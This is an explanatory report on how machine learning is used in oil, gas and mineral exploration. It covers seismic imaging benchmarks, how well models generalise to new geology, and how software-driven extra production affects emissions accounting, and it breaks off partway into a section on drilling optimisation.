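# Machine learning in oil, gas and mineral exploration and its effect on emissions

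## How oil, gas and metals are found, and which emissions are counted

In machine learning, software adjusts its own settings until its outputs match known answers, then applies those settings to new data. Oil, gas and mining companies use it to interpret images of the underground, decide where to drill, steer the drill bit, run wells and pumps, and rank areas by how likely they are to hold ore. The International Energy Agency's overview *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* also lists predictive maintenance (repairing equipment before it fails), regulatory compliance and leak detection among the uses in oil and gas.

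These uses can lower or raise greenhouse gas emissions. Software that finds a methane leak, or cuts the fuel a platform burns, lowers the emissions from producing each barrel. But software can also help a company find a new field or draw more oil from an old one, which brings more fuel to market, and most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it. Assessments of AI and climate usually compare the electricity that data centres use with the emissions that AI might help avoid. In Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026), Holly Alpine, who co-wrote an August 2026 study of AI and fossil fuel production, objects that this comparison leaves out the additional fuel.

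### From seismic survey to declining field

Oil and gas form when heat and pressure alter organic matter in a source rock over millions of years. They seep upwards through pores in the rock until they meet a layer they cannot pass through, called the seal. Where the seal has a suitable shape, such as a dome, the oil and gas collect beneath it in a porous reservoir rock, usually sandstone or limestone. Geologists call this arrangement a trap, and a suspected trap that nobody has yet drilled is a prospect. The main exception is shale oil, which stays in the source rock until companies fracture the rock to release it.

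The search usually starts with a seismic survey. A ship tows air guns, or trucks shake the ground, and thousands of sensors record the sound that reflects from boundaries between rock layers. The recordings show how long each echo took to return, and converting that time to a depth requires the speed of sound in the rock. If an echo returns after 2 seconds, and sound travels through the overlying rock at an average of 3,000 metres a second, the boundary is 3,000 metres down, because the sound covers the distance twice. Nobody knows that speed exactly before drilling, and if it is 5% higher than assumed, the boundary is 150 metres deeper. Computers turn millions of recordings into a three-dimensional image, in which interpreters trace layers, faults (fractures along which rock has slipped) and possible traps.

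Even with a good image, only an exploration well can settle whether a trap holds oil. Engineers lower instruments down the well to measure properties such as natural radioactivity and electrical resistance, from which they infer the type of rock, its porosity, and whether the pores hold oil or salt water. Many wells find nothing worth producing, even near known oil. In April 2026 the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, Norway's petroleum regulator, announced that the oil company Equinor and its partners had drilled a dry well just east of the Visund field in the North Sea (notice listed with the Directorate's *Advanced methods can curb production decline*, 2026).

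After a discovery, the company appraises the field by drilling more wells to learn how far the oil extends and how readily it flows. It also builds a reservoir model, a grid of cells, each with its own porosity, permeability (how easily fluid moves through the rock) and fluid content. Engineers simulate flow through the grid to forecast output under different plans. Most of the spending comes in the next stage, development, when the company pays for platforms, wells and pipelines. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *Effective resource management in mature areas*, the effort to get the highest possible recovery from a field begins at this stage, while engineers are still designing the facilities.

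An oil field's output climbs, levels off and then declines as pressure falls and water reaches the wells. Operators slow the decline by injecting water or gas to push oil toward the wells and by drilling extra wells into pockets the first ones missed. They also use enhanced oil recovery, in which heat, chemicals or injected gases free oil that water leaves behind.

How much work remains at each stage varies by region. The North Sea has been explored for 60 years, and the Norwegian Offshore Directorate classes most of its remaining oil and gas as volumes that companies have already approved or assessed for recovery. In the Barents Sea, most of the expected oil and gas is still undiscovered. A tool for finding traps is therefore more useful in the Barents Sea, while a tool for managing old reservoirs is more useful in the North Sea.

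A tool's likely effect on emissions also depends on the stage at which it is used. In *Counting own goals*, a paper on digital technology in the oil and gas industry, Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026) classify tools by their intended effect. They list higher production and better recovery as the aims for seismic imaging, reservoir simulation and drilling. The aims for pipelines and refineries are mainly lower costs, less downtime and greater safety. Roussilhe and colleagues argue that cost savings are not neutral either, since a company may reinvest the money in more extraction.

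### From regional data to an ore estimate

A mineral deposit counts as ore when it holds enough metal, in a form that a plant can process, to repay the cost of mining. Such deposits are rare, and one may be a kilometre across in a geological belt hundreds of kilometres long, so exploration involves narrowing down the search area.

Geologists begin with regional data, much of it from government surveys: geological maps, airborne measurements of gravity and the magnetic field, and chemical analyses of soil and stream sediment. A magnetic anomaly may mark a body of once-molten rock that drove hot, metal-bearing fluids through the surrounding rock. Traces of copper in a stream may come from a source uphill. Prospectivity mapping combines these data and scores each patch of ground by how likely it is to hold a deposit. Field crews then sample the most promising ground, run more closely spaced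 surveys over it and choose drilling targets.

The drill brings up cylinders of rock, called core, and a laboratory measures the metal in them. A company can't tell much about a deposit's size from one good hole, so it drills a pattern of holes and estimates the grade (metal content) of each block of rock between them as a weighted average of nearby samples. The total is a mineral resource. A resource of 100 million tonnes at 0.8% copper, for instance, contains 800,000 tonnes of copper. Reporting codes for mining companies divide resources by confidence into inferred, indicated and measured, and a company may call part of the indicated and measured tonnage a reserve only after engineering and economic studies show that mining it would be profitable. Companies abandon most prospects well before that stage.

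### Reserves, resources and the recovery factor

Oil companies make similar distinctions. Suppose a reservoir contains 1,000 million barrels of oil in place. The technically recoverable resources are the 450 million barrels that known technology could extract, whatever the cost. The reserves are the 350 million barrels that would repay the cost of producing them at present prices. The recovery factor is the share of the oil in place that the field eventually produces, here 35%. Once the wells have produced 150 million barrels, reserves of 200 million remain.

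If the oil price falls until 50 million of the remaining barrels are unprofitable to produce, reserves drop to 150 million barrels and the expected recovery factor drops to 30%, though nothing underground has changed. If instead the price holds and better-placed wells raise the recovery factor from 35% to 40%, the field yields 50 million barrels more than planned. Drilling the same wells faster would produce the oil sooner without necessarily increasing the total.

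Cook (2015), in *The Resource Hierarchy Relationship*, writes the general rule as an inequality:

0 ≤ economically recoverable ≤ technically recoverable ≤ originally in place

Official definitions follow the same order. Sieminski (2012), then head of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), told Congress that estimates of technically recoverable resources disregard economics and include oil that geologists expect but have not found. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) defines proved reserves much more strictly, as volumes recoverable with "reasonable certainty" under existing economic and operating conditions. For onshore fields in the 48 contiguous US states, EIA put proved reserves at 38.8 billion barrels in January 2020 and technically recoverable oil at 267.9 billion, nearly seven times as much. To interpret an announcement that AI could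 "unlock" a billion barrels, readers need to know which of these quantities it refers to.

A rise in reserves also does not show that new software caused it. US proved oil reserves fell from 46.4 to 46.0 billion barrels during 2024, and EIA lists new technology as one of several reasons such totals change from year to year, along with prices, costs, discoveries, reappraisal of existing fields and production. The National Academies describe how estimates for known fields have also tended to grow over time as companies keep drilling and improve their methods. That growth began long before the present wave of AI, so a fair test of a tool has to account for how much the estimate would have risen without it.

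*Every last drop*, a study by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, estimates the oil in place in conventional fields at over 8 trillion barrels, excluding the contiguous United States and oil sands. Companies have already produced 15% of this oil and expect to produce another 14%, for an average recovery factor of 29%. Raising that factor by one percentage point would yield about 80 billion more barrels.

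### Training a model on rock that nobody can see

In the most common form of machine learning, the developer starts with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers. The inputs might be small pieces of a seismic image, each with a label marking the pixels where an interpreter drew a fault. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that calculates the probability of a fault at each pixel. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the labels, and the training program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss. The developer then tests the model on examples kept out of training. A model that does well in training but badly on this test set has overfitted, meaning that its parameters reproduce the training examples rather than a pattern that holds elsewhere.

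Machine learning works best with many examples and reliable answers, and subsurface data provide neither. A borehole 20 centimetres wide has a cross-section of about 0.03 square metres, so twenty of them cover less than one square metre of a 1,000-square-kilometre survey, which is a billion square metres. Logging instruments measure a little way into the surrounding rock, but nearly everything between the wells must be inferred. Wells are also a biased sample, because companies drill where they already expect oil. A single exploration well at sea can cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies don't drill them just to improve training data.

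Interpreters can supply more labels by tracing faults and layers by hand, but the work is slow and two experts may draw the same fault differently. A model trained on one expert's lines can at best reproduce that expert's judgement, and a high score against those lines does not prove that the fault exists. Developers often turn to synthetic data, inventing a piece of geology and simulating its seismic recording, so that they know where its faults and layers are. However, real rock and real noise may not resemble the simulation. Neighbouring slices of one survey look almost alike, so a developer who trains on some and tests on the others learns little about how the model will perform in a different basin. Mineral exploration also has few positive examples, since a region may have only a few dozen known deposits, and few trustworthy negative ones, since ground without a known deposit may just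 be undrilled.

Exploration used statistics and machine learning long before generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In the early 1950s Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, developed a statistical method for estimating gold grades between samples. The French mathematician Georges Matheron later formalised it as kriging, and machine-learning textbooks now teach much the same mathematics as Gaussian process regression. Geophysicists were trying small neural networks on seismic data by the 1990s. According to the IEA, oil companies ran some of the world's fastest supercomputers in 2000. Exploration was also among the first uses of CUDA, the system that the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2006 for general computing on graphics processors, according to Roussilhe and colleagues. They cite a 2024 review by Saputelli and colleagues which found that companies were still scaling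 up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). They also caution that the industry's literature uses "AI", "big data" and "digital twin" loosely. A company that reports a gain from AI may therefore be describing anything from a new neural network to better sensors and a dashboard.

### Emissions from computing, extraction and burning

Computing causes emissions through the electricity that data centres use. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* puts AI and data centres at about 1.5% of world electricity use in 2024 and roughly 0.5% of CO2 emissions from energy. Oil, gas and mining software accounts for only part of that.

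Extraction causes emissions on site from turbines, drilling rigs, flaring (burning off unwanted gas) and methane leaks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* puts the warming effect of unburned methane at about 28 times that of the same mass of CO2. A company's operational emissions are its site emissions plus those from generating the electricity it buys. Companies often report them as emissions intensity, the amount emitted per unit produced.

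Burning the fuel releases far more. The EPA factor for crude oil is 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel. An average barrel contains 5.80 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and crude oil contains 20.31 kilograms of carbon per million Btu. Multiplying these figures together, and then by 44/12 (the ratio of the mass of a CO2 molecule to that of a carbon atom), gives 432 kilograms of CO2. The EPA assumes that all the carbon burns, and it excludes emissions from extraction and refining. Its figures for natural gas imply about 0.31 tonnes for the same amount of energy. Barrels of oil equivalent combine oil and gas by energy content, so a total in that unit can't be converted to CO2 without knowing the shares of oil and gas.

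Emissions per barrel can fall while total emissions rise, as a second hypothetical field shows. It produces 10 million barrels a year and emits 20 kilograms of CO2 per barrel on site, or 200,000 tonnes a year. New software cuts the intensity by a quarter, to 15 kilograms per barrel, and raises annual output to 15 million barrels. Site emissions rise to 225,000 tonnes, and burning the additional 5 million barrels releases about 2.15 million tonnes more. Metals such as copper are not burned as fuel, so a mine's emissions come mostly from its diesel, its electricity and the processing of its ore.

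### Scopes 1 to 3 and enabled emissions

Companies sort their emissions under the rules of the GHG Protocol, the body whose standards most corporate climate reports follow. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers the generation of the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from purchased goods to the use of the products it sells. The protocol's basic corporate standard requires Scopes 1 and 2 and leaves companies latitude over Scope 3. The same tonne of CO2 can appear in two companies' accounts under different scopes, or in only one of them:

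| Source of emissions | In the oil company's accounts | In its cloud supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the supplier's data centre | Scope 3, purchased services | Scope 2 |
| Gas burned in the oil company's own turbines | Scope 1 | Usually absent |
| Electricity bought to run pumps | Scope 2 | Usually absent |
| Customers burning the oil | Scope 3, use of sold products | Usually absent |

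The last column is the reason for the term "enabled emissions", which means emissions from extra fossil fuel production and use that a supplier's technology helped make possible. The Enabled Emissions Campaign's *Hold Big Tech accountable for enabling the fossil fuel industry* defines them in nearly the same way. Former sustainability staff of technology companies lead that campaign, and the term reflects their criticism, but it is reasonable to ask how large these emissions are whatever one thinks of the campaign. People disagree about whether suppliers should have to report them. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a draft that is not in force, would add only an optional category for activities that a company's services enable.

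The simplest estimate multiplies the number of additional barrels by the EPA factor. Roussilhe and colleagues do this for a Microsoft project with a shale subsidiary of ExxonMobil. Microsoft had projected up to 50,000 extra barrels a day by 2025, which gives about 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 for that year after allowing for downtime. They call the figure conservative because shale oil takes more energy to extract than conventional oil. In other respects it is likely to be too high, because it uses Microsoft's forecast rather than measured output and counts every barrel as an addition to world consumption. Some of those barrels would only have replaced oil from another producer, an effect known as market displacement.

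## Benchmark and field tests of machine learning for seismic imaging

Researchers have used machine learning to estimate the speed of sound in rock, which a seismic image depends on, and to interpret the finished image. Some of the results are impressive, but most of the tests use either synthetic models of rock or surveys that people have already interpreted. A high score on such a test does not show that a company would find more oil.

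### How full-waveform inversion works

Full-waveform inversion searches for the model of the subsurface whose simulated waves best match the recorded ones. In *SubsurfaceGen* (2026), Stitt, Rathore and colleagues call it the gold standard for subsurface imaging. The model, m, is a grid that assigns a sound speed to every cell of rock. The search has five steps:

1. Guess m. Geophysicists usually start from a smooth model based on the arrival times of the waves.
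2. Simulate the survey. For each position of the air gun, a computer solves the wave equation through m and keeps the pressure that the sensors would have recorded. These simulated recordings are F(m).
3. Compare them with the real recordings, d. The misfit is J(m) = ½‖F(m) − d‖², or half the sum of the squared differences over every source, sensor and moment in time.
4. Calculate how J would change if the speed in each cell rose slightly. The usual method feeds the differences back into the model from the sensor positions, which gives the answer for every cell at the cost of roughly one more simulation per source.
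5. Adjust all the speeds a little in the direction that lowers J, then return to step 2 and repeat until J stops falling.

In its simplest form, the wave equation in step 2 is

(1/v²) ∂²p/∂t² − ∇²p = s

where p is the pressure at each point and time, v is the sound speed at that point and s is the air gun's signal. If v is known, a computer can calculate p directly. Inversion has to go the other way, from p at a few sensors to v everywhere below them.

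The search is slow because it simulates every source in every round. A survey with 10,000 source positions and 50 rounds needs about a million 3D simulations, since step 4 adds a second simulation for each source in each round. Finer detail takes even more computation, because halving the cell width produces eight times as many cells and requires twice as many time steps. According to Stitt and colleagues, a realistic 3D survey can take millions of core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour).

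The search can also settle on a wrong answer, because each round only adjusts the current guess to reduce the mismatch between the simulated and recorded waves. In the earlier example, the echo from a boundary 3,000 metres down arrives after 2 seconds. If the guessed speed of sound is 5% too high, the simulated echo arrives at about 1.905 seconds. If the wave has 5 cycles per second, its peaks are 0.2 seconds apart, so the nearest recorded peak is the right one and the next round lowers the guessed speed. At 10 cycles per second, there is another recorded peak at 1.9 seconds. The search matches that one instead, raises the guessed speed slightly, and stops. Geophysicists call this cycle skipping. They try to avoid it by starting with low frequencies and adding higher ones later, but recordings often contain little usable signal at the lowest frequencies.

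A model that closely matches the surface recordings may still be wrong, because different arrangements of rock can produce nearly the same recordings. Geophysicists therefore add a penalty to J that favours certain models, for example smooth ones or ones with few sharp boundaries.

### What a trained network changes

The most radical approach trains a network to turn recordings straight into velocities, without a search. Developers create many velocity models, simulate the recordings for each, and train the network on the results. InversionNet, published by Wu and Lin, is the usual reference point. Once trained, such a network handles a new set of recordings in a single pass, and it can't get stuck in a cycle skip because it doesn't search. Developers still have to run the simulations, but only once, in advance. The disadvantage is that the single pass doesn't check whether the predicted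 rock would produce the recordings.

A network can instead supply a starting model for conventional inversion. If waveforms simulated from that model are within half a cycle of the recordings, the inversion should converge on the right answer, and each round of inversion tests the model against the recordings. *Improving Full Waveform Inversion in Large Model Era* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its network predicts a velocity map, and a short search then reduces the misfit by adjusting the network's compressed code for the map, which keeps the result geologically plausible. In *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding* (2026), the classical inversion comes first and a network corrects its remaining errors.

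Other hybrids use wave physics during training or during the search for a velocity model. *Unsupervised Learning of Full-Waveform Inversion* (2021) connects a network and a wave simulator in a loop. The network estimates velocities from recordings, the simulator computes recordings from those velocities, and training reduces the difference between the computed and original recordings. This needs no examples with known velocities, although Feng and colleagues note that such methods lose some accuracy and still depend on computationally intensive simulation. More recent work uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Decoupled Latent Optimization of Diffusion Models for Full Waveform Inversion* (2026) and *Physical-State-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Full-Waveform Inversion* (2026) both train a diffusion model on example velocity models and use it, instead of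 a hand-written penalty, to steer the search toward plausible geology.

Developers can also keep the search unchanged and replace the simulator, the part that takes the most computation, with a faster network. Stitt and colleagues tried this on large models, where the network had to predict the waves in chunks, using each chunk as the input for the next. The error grew about tenfold between the first chunk and the end of the five-second simulation. When they supplied correct snapshots of the wave at intervals and had the network fill the gaps, the error fell to about a sixth, but a conventional simulator has to produce those snapshots.

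### OpenFWI and its successors

Researchers mostly compare these methods on OpenFWI, a public collection of synthetic velocity models and simulated recordings. The version in *Unsupervised Learning of Full-Waveform Inversion* had 108,000 sets of recordings, some paired with velocity maps. Each map was a 70-by-70 grid with two to four layers, and the curved layers followed a sine function. A larger release in 2022 added more varied structures. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Scale Data-Driven Full Waveform Inversion* (2023), BigFWI, a network trained on many of the OpenFWI datasets together, did better on almost all of them than InversionNets trained on less data.

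Feng and colleagues then built a network with about a billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest BigFWI. They used a diffusion model to generate extra velocity maps, then simulated recordings for each. The average error on OpenFWI fell from 0.0432 for the largest BigFWI to 0.0136, on a scale where the full range of velocities runs from −1 to 1. Velocities range from 1,500 to 4,500 metres a second, so the error fell from about 65 to 20 metres a second. The remaining error is less than 1% of the speed of sound in typical rock. The final search against the recordings contributed only about 3 metres a second of the improvement.

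These scores are very good, but the test problem is small. The OpenFWI models that Stitt and colleagues describe are 0.7 kilometres across, and the recordings last one second. Oil reservoirs and carbon stores usually lie several kilometres down, and imaging them takes recordings of five seconds or more. OpenFWI also treats rock as a fluid that carries only pressure waves, although real rock also carries shear waves, which move it from side to side.

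Later datasets remove some of these simplifications. *E^FWI* (2023) provides eight datasets with both pressure and shear waves. *GeoFWI3D* (2026) is a three-dimensional extension of a collection that includes folds, faults and salt. Stitt and colleagues built 42 models, each 10 kilometres long, 10 kilometres wide and 6.19 kilometres deep, that imitate places such as the Gulf of Mexico and the Dutch North Sea. Their simulated recordings last eight seconds, but the simulations run on two-dimensional slices and still leave out shear waves.

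### Marking faults, salt and layers

Once there is an image, interpretation becomes what computer scientists call segmentation: the network assigns a class, such as "fault" or "not fault", to every pixel. Researchers score the result by how far the predicted region P overlaps the labelled region G. The two common measures are

intersection over union = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

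Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Plain accuracy would be useless for faults. They often fill less than 2% of a survey, so a network that marked none would be more than 98% accurate.

*Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding*, a review of a decade of work by Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats FaultSeg3D as the turning point for fault detection. For FaultSeg3D, Xinming Wu and others wrote a program in 2019 that built rock layers, folded them, cut them with faults and simulated the seismic image. They trained a U-Net on about 200 of these synthetic volumes, each 128 samples on each side. A U-Net shrinks an image to capture its broad structure, then restores it to full size, using shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The trained network detected faults in several real surveys, and within two years most work on 3D fault segmentation was using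 the same synthetic data, according to *MD Loss* (2021).

Salt matters to oil companies because it can seal a trap and because it distorts the image of everything beneath it. The early landmark in using machine learning to identify salt was a 2018 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The seismic data company TGS released 4,000 images labelled by people, and the contest drew many entrants from outside the field. Training on synthetic data has worked less well for salt than for faults, which Dou and colleagues attribute to the great variety of salt shapes and their ambiguous appearance in seismic images.

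Horizons, the boundaries between layers, are harder to interpret than faults because each one must be followed across a whole survey, including where faults have broken it. One solution is for the network to assign every point a relative geological age. A horizon is then the surface that joins points of equal age, and a fault is a sudden jump in age. This works across many surveys but can fail badly where the layers are strongly deformed. Dou and colleagues conclude that only fault interpretation is close to stable, large-scale use in industry. Even so, networks miss deep faults with weak reflections and produce many false ones in noisy data.

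### Seismic foundation models

Labels are scarce, but unlabelled seismic images are plentiful. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on unlabelled data and then reuse for many tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, uses an exercise whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in an image after most of it has been hidden. Sheng and colleagues pretrained a model called SFM this way in 2025, on data from 192 surveys around the world.

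Ordoñez, Forgaard and colleagues (2026), a team that included staff of the oil companies Equinor and Aker BP, used the same exercise in *The NCS-Model* on 829 seismic volumes (27 terabytes) from the Norwegian continental shelf. They hid 85% of each input. Training each version of the model took only about 250 hours of graphics-processor time. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output, in most tests with 100 labelled points per class. Four tests used Norwegian data, and their targets included salt and "flat spots" (level reflections that can mark where oil or gas meets water). A fifth used the Penobscot survey off Nova Scotia.

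The best version, which uses four vertical slices through the same spot, had the highest average score. On salt it did slightly worse than DINOv3, a vision model trained on ordinary photographs, but the gap was within the variation between runs. Ordoñez and colleagues acknowledge that the Norwegian test surveys may overlap with the areas used in pretraining, and that one survey from outside Norway is not enough to show how well the model works elsewhere.

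*SeisDFE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is much larger. It started from DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters, and continued training on 5.34 million images from more than 500 seismic volumes. Two copies of the network were shown different crops of the same image, and one was trained to match the other's output. As training went on, the network began to link unrelated patches of rock, so a later stage was used to prevent this. The table gives the scores as intersection over union, averaged over the classes.

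| Test | SeisDFE | DINOv3 (photographs) | NCS-Model (2D version) | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, 5 labelled images | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Rock units in a Dutch survey, 2 labelled sections | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Salt, full training set | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Faults, full training set | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The salt images come from the TGS competition, but Guo and colleagues used their own split of the labelled images, so these scores can't be compared with the competition's leaderboard. The advantage of seismic pretraining is largest when labels are scarcest, the case that matters most in a new area. Seismic pretraining did not help on faults, though, and the model trained on photographs stayed slightly ahead. Guo and colleagues think this is because faults are thin and local, while salt and rock units form broad patterns.

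The ranking of the older models also depends on who runs the test. DINOv3 beat both of them on salt and faults here, but scored below them on average in tests by Ordoñez and colleagues. The table uses the two-dimensional version of the NCS-Model, which is not its developers' best version.

These results do not show that a foundation model beats a good specialised network. Guo and colleagues trained U-Nets with 24 million parameters on synthetic data for faults, caves and geological age, and ran them alongside SeisDFE on real surveys. The SeisDFE faults looked more continuous, and the U-Net's age maps looked too smooth. But the surveys had no complete labels, so the team compared the results by eye.

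### Performance on unfamiliar geology

Trained networks are weakest in areas with little drilling or interpretation, which is where exploration companies most need help. Stitt and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy for networks that convert seismic recordings directly into velocities. They trained three designs on five geological settings, then tested them on new slices from the same settings and on models of the Penobscot area, which they had kept out of training. The errors are root mean square values in metres per second.

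| Network | Training slices | New slices, familiar settings | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| InversionNet | 72 | 260 | 603 |
| Transformer | 141 | 240 | 526 |
| Convolutional network | 56 | 136 | 459 |

The best network's error more than tripled in the unfamiliar setting. In rock that carries sound at 3,000 metres a second, an error of 459 metres a second is about 15%, three times the error that caused a cycle skip in the earlier example. Such a prediction could be a poor starting model as well as a poor final answer. A real survey would probably be harder still, because the same equation generated all the training and test recordings here. Stitt and colleagues warn that networks trained on their data need further validation before real-world use.

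Larger models handle unfamiliar geology better, but still do worse on it than on familiar geology. Feng and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model on six well-known artificial models of the subsurface, including Marmousi, an intricate cross-section that geophysicists have used since the 1990s. The billion-parameter model's average error was 140 metres a second, against 199 for the better of the two BigFWI versions, and it recovered the outlines of salt bodies although its training data contained none. However, its error was seven times higher than on OpenFWI, and the team had shrunk every test model to the same 70-by-70 grid. Learned simulators show the same pattern. *Generative wave propagator* (2026) reports errors about ten times larger on Marmousi than on familiar models, although the simulated waves still arrived at the right times.

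For faults there are tests on real surveys. Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, trained eight network designs on three datasets in more than 200 combinations. The datasets were FaultSeg3D, hand-drawn labels for the F3 block in the Dutch North Sea (called CRACKS), and labels for the Thebe gas field off north-western Australia. These are the Dice scores for one U-Net design:

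| Training data | Tested on FaultSeg3D | Tested on CRACKS | Tested on Thebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| CRACKS | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Thebe | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| FaultSeg3D, then CRACKS | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| FaultSeg3D, then Thebe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The network trained only on synthetic faults (FaultSeg3D) scored less than half as high on the Dutch survey (CRACKS) as on its own test set, and it almost completely failed on the Australian one (Thebe). Further training on the CRACKS labels closed the gap on the Dutch survey and worked a little better than training on those labels alone. Starting with synthetic data didn't help on Thebe, where a network trained only on Thebe scored slightly higher. Further training on CRACKS also cut the score on FaultSeg3D from 0.42 to 0.08, so a company can't assume that a network adapted to a new survey still works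 on the previous one.

The low numbers partly reflect how harsh the Dice score is on thin lines. If a fault and its prediction are both three pixels wide, and the prediction is two pixels to one side, Dice is only 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33, though an interpreter might be quite happy with it. Nor is the drop purely geological. The Thebe images have much lower contrast than the others, and Quesada and colleagues suggest that better rescaling before training could close some of the gap. They also tried two methods designed to align data from different surveys. These scored 0.28 and 0.32 on Thebe, well above further training, but did much worse than it on the Dutch survey. (They ran these methods on a different version of the U-Net, so the comparison is not exact.)

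Companies can work around much of this problem by labelling part of each new survey and tuning the model on it. Dou and colleagues report that most models need such tuning to reach acceptable accuracy in a new area, and they cite a 2020 study by Cunha and colleagues that adapted a network trained on synthetic data to the F3 block using a single interpreted section. Foundation models reduce the work of starting in a new basin, but their strong results on unseen surveys also rely on some local labels, so someone must still be able to interpret part of the local data correctly.

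### Uncertainty and disagreement between interpreters

A company could tolerate more errors if it could reliably tell where a network was likely to be wrong. One common method repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and treats places where the results vary as uncertain. Another trains several networks and compares their predictions. Both methods can miss errors because networks trained on the same simulated rock can make the same mistake.

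Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee. If 90% of a network's errors on 1,000 models with known speeds are below 150 metres a second, a range of 150 metres a second either side of a new prediction should contain the true speed about 90% of the time, provided the new rock resembles those models. *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding* points out that field data never meet this condition. It proposes holding back the recordings from some air-gun shots, simulating those shots through the predicted rock, and resetting the ranges according to the mismatch. This method is promising for real surveys because it needs no knowledge of the true rock, but so far it has been tested only on synthetic data.

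Networks can also add false features. *Bayesian full waveform inversion with learned prior using deep convolutional autoencoder* (2025) describes an inversion that produces an average model and a spread around it. On Marmousi, which was unlike the network's training data, the inversion recovered the broad background but filled the average model with marked artefacts from the network. An interpreter without the true model might have mistaken some of these for geology.

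Real surveys usually have no true model to compare against. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) explains that people struggle to place faults exactly because images blur close to the fault, processing leaves false features, and there is little to check against away from boreholes. Dou and colleagues add that even experienced interpreters struggle to interpret the same volume consistently. The CRACKS dataset shows this disagreement through labels for the same 400 sections from an expert and 32 interpreters of varying skill.

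A score on field data measures how closely a network agrees with an interpreter, so a network may score lower for finding a real fault that the interpreter missed. A Dice score of 0.38 would be much easier to judge if a second expert were also scored against the first. If the second expert scored 0.45, the network would be nearly as good as a person, and if the expert scored 0.8, it would be far behind.

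### Time saved

Speed has to be tested separately from accuracy, and the evidence on computing time is good. Dou and colleagues say that a trained network can be several orders of magnitude more efficient than traditional workflows at tasks such as fault detection. Ordoñez and colleagues processed a volume of about a billion samples in 12 to 20 seconds on a single graphics card. An interpreter could then click on one example of a feature and get a map of similar places across the whole volume within seconds.

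Working time includes labelling part of the new survey, tuning the network, removing false faults and joining up broken ones. Dou and colleagues warn that correcting a network interactively can add substantially to the manual work where there are many small, connected faults. The saving also depends on how much of a project the tool covers. If tracing faults takes 4 weeks of a 20-week project, doing it instantly saves only 20% of the time. A claim such as the consultants', that a year of processing became two weeks, can be tested only if the company shows which tasks it counted and whether the results were as good. Faster interpretation could affect emissions even without better accuracy, because a company could assess more prospects or start production sooner.

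### From better images to better wells

Guo and colleagues, Ordoñez and colleagues, and Quesada and colleagues all measure how closely predictions match labels. None of them compares a prediction with what a later well found, so a company can't use their scores to estimate how many dry holes it would avoid.

Higher scores on fault-detection benchmarks are probably only loosely linked to drilling success, because a prospect holds oil only if several conditions are met at once. Suppose the trap, reservoir rock, seal and oil supply each have an independent 70% chance of being present. The chance of success is then 0.7⁴, or 24%. If better images let a company choose prospects where the trap exists 85% of the time, success would rise to 29%. That would be worth a lot to the company, but most of its wells would still fail, for reasons that clearer images of faults do little to address. An increase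 in Dice score from 0.33 to 0.38 might not change the choice of prospect at all if the additional faults detected are not the ones that trap the oil.

In a convincing test, interpreters would assess the same prospects with and without the software and record the expected depth of each layer, the position of the faults and the chance of finding oil before drilling. Drilling would then show which forecasts were closer. The company would need to publish failures as well as discoveries. Success rates alone would settle little, because with 100 wells chosen using the software and 100 chosen without it, chance would often produce a gap of five percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a 29% success rate from a 24% one would take more than a thousand wells in each group. Depth forecasts would give an answer sooner, because even dry wells test them.

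## Trials of machine learning in drilling and reservoir management

Software for drilling and production should be easier to test than software for interpreting seismic images, because a company learns within days or weeks how fast the bit cut or how much oil a well produced. Companies have published many trials and reported gains in most of them. However, many of the trials cover only a few wells, and the software vendor's employees often wrote the reports.

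### Choosing the weight and speed of the bit

A drilling rig cuts rock by pushing down on a bit and turning it. The driller sets the downward force, called weight on bit, and the rotation speed. These affect the rate of penetration (ROP), the speed at which the hole gets longer, usually measured in feet or metres an hour. More weight and faster rotation increase ROP up to a point, but too much weight can stall the motor or wear out the bit, and certain rotation speeds make the long string of pipe vibrate.

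Engineers judge how efficiently a bit is cutting by its mechanical specific energy (MSE), the energy it takes to remove a unit volume of rock:

MSE = WOB/A + 2πNT/(A·ROP)

WOB is the weight on bit in newtons, A is the cross-sectional area of the bit in square metres, N is the rotation speed in turns per second, T is the torque (turning force) on the bit in newton-metres, and ROP is in metres per second. The first term is the work done by pushing and the second is the work done by turning.

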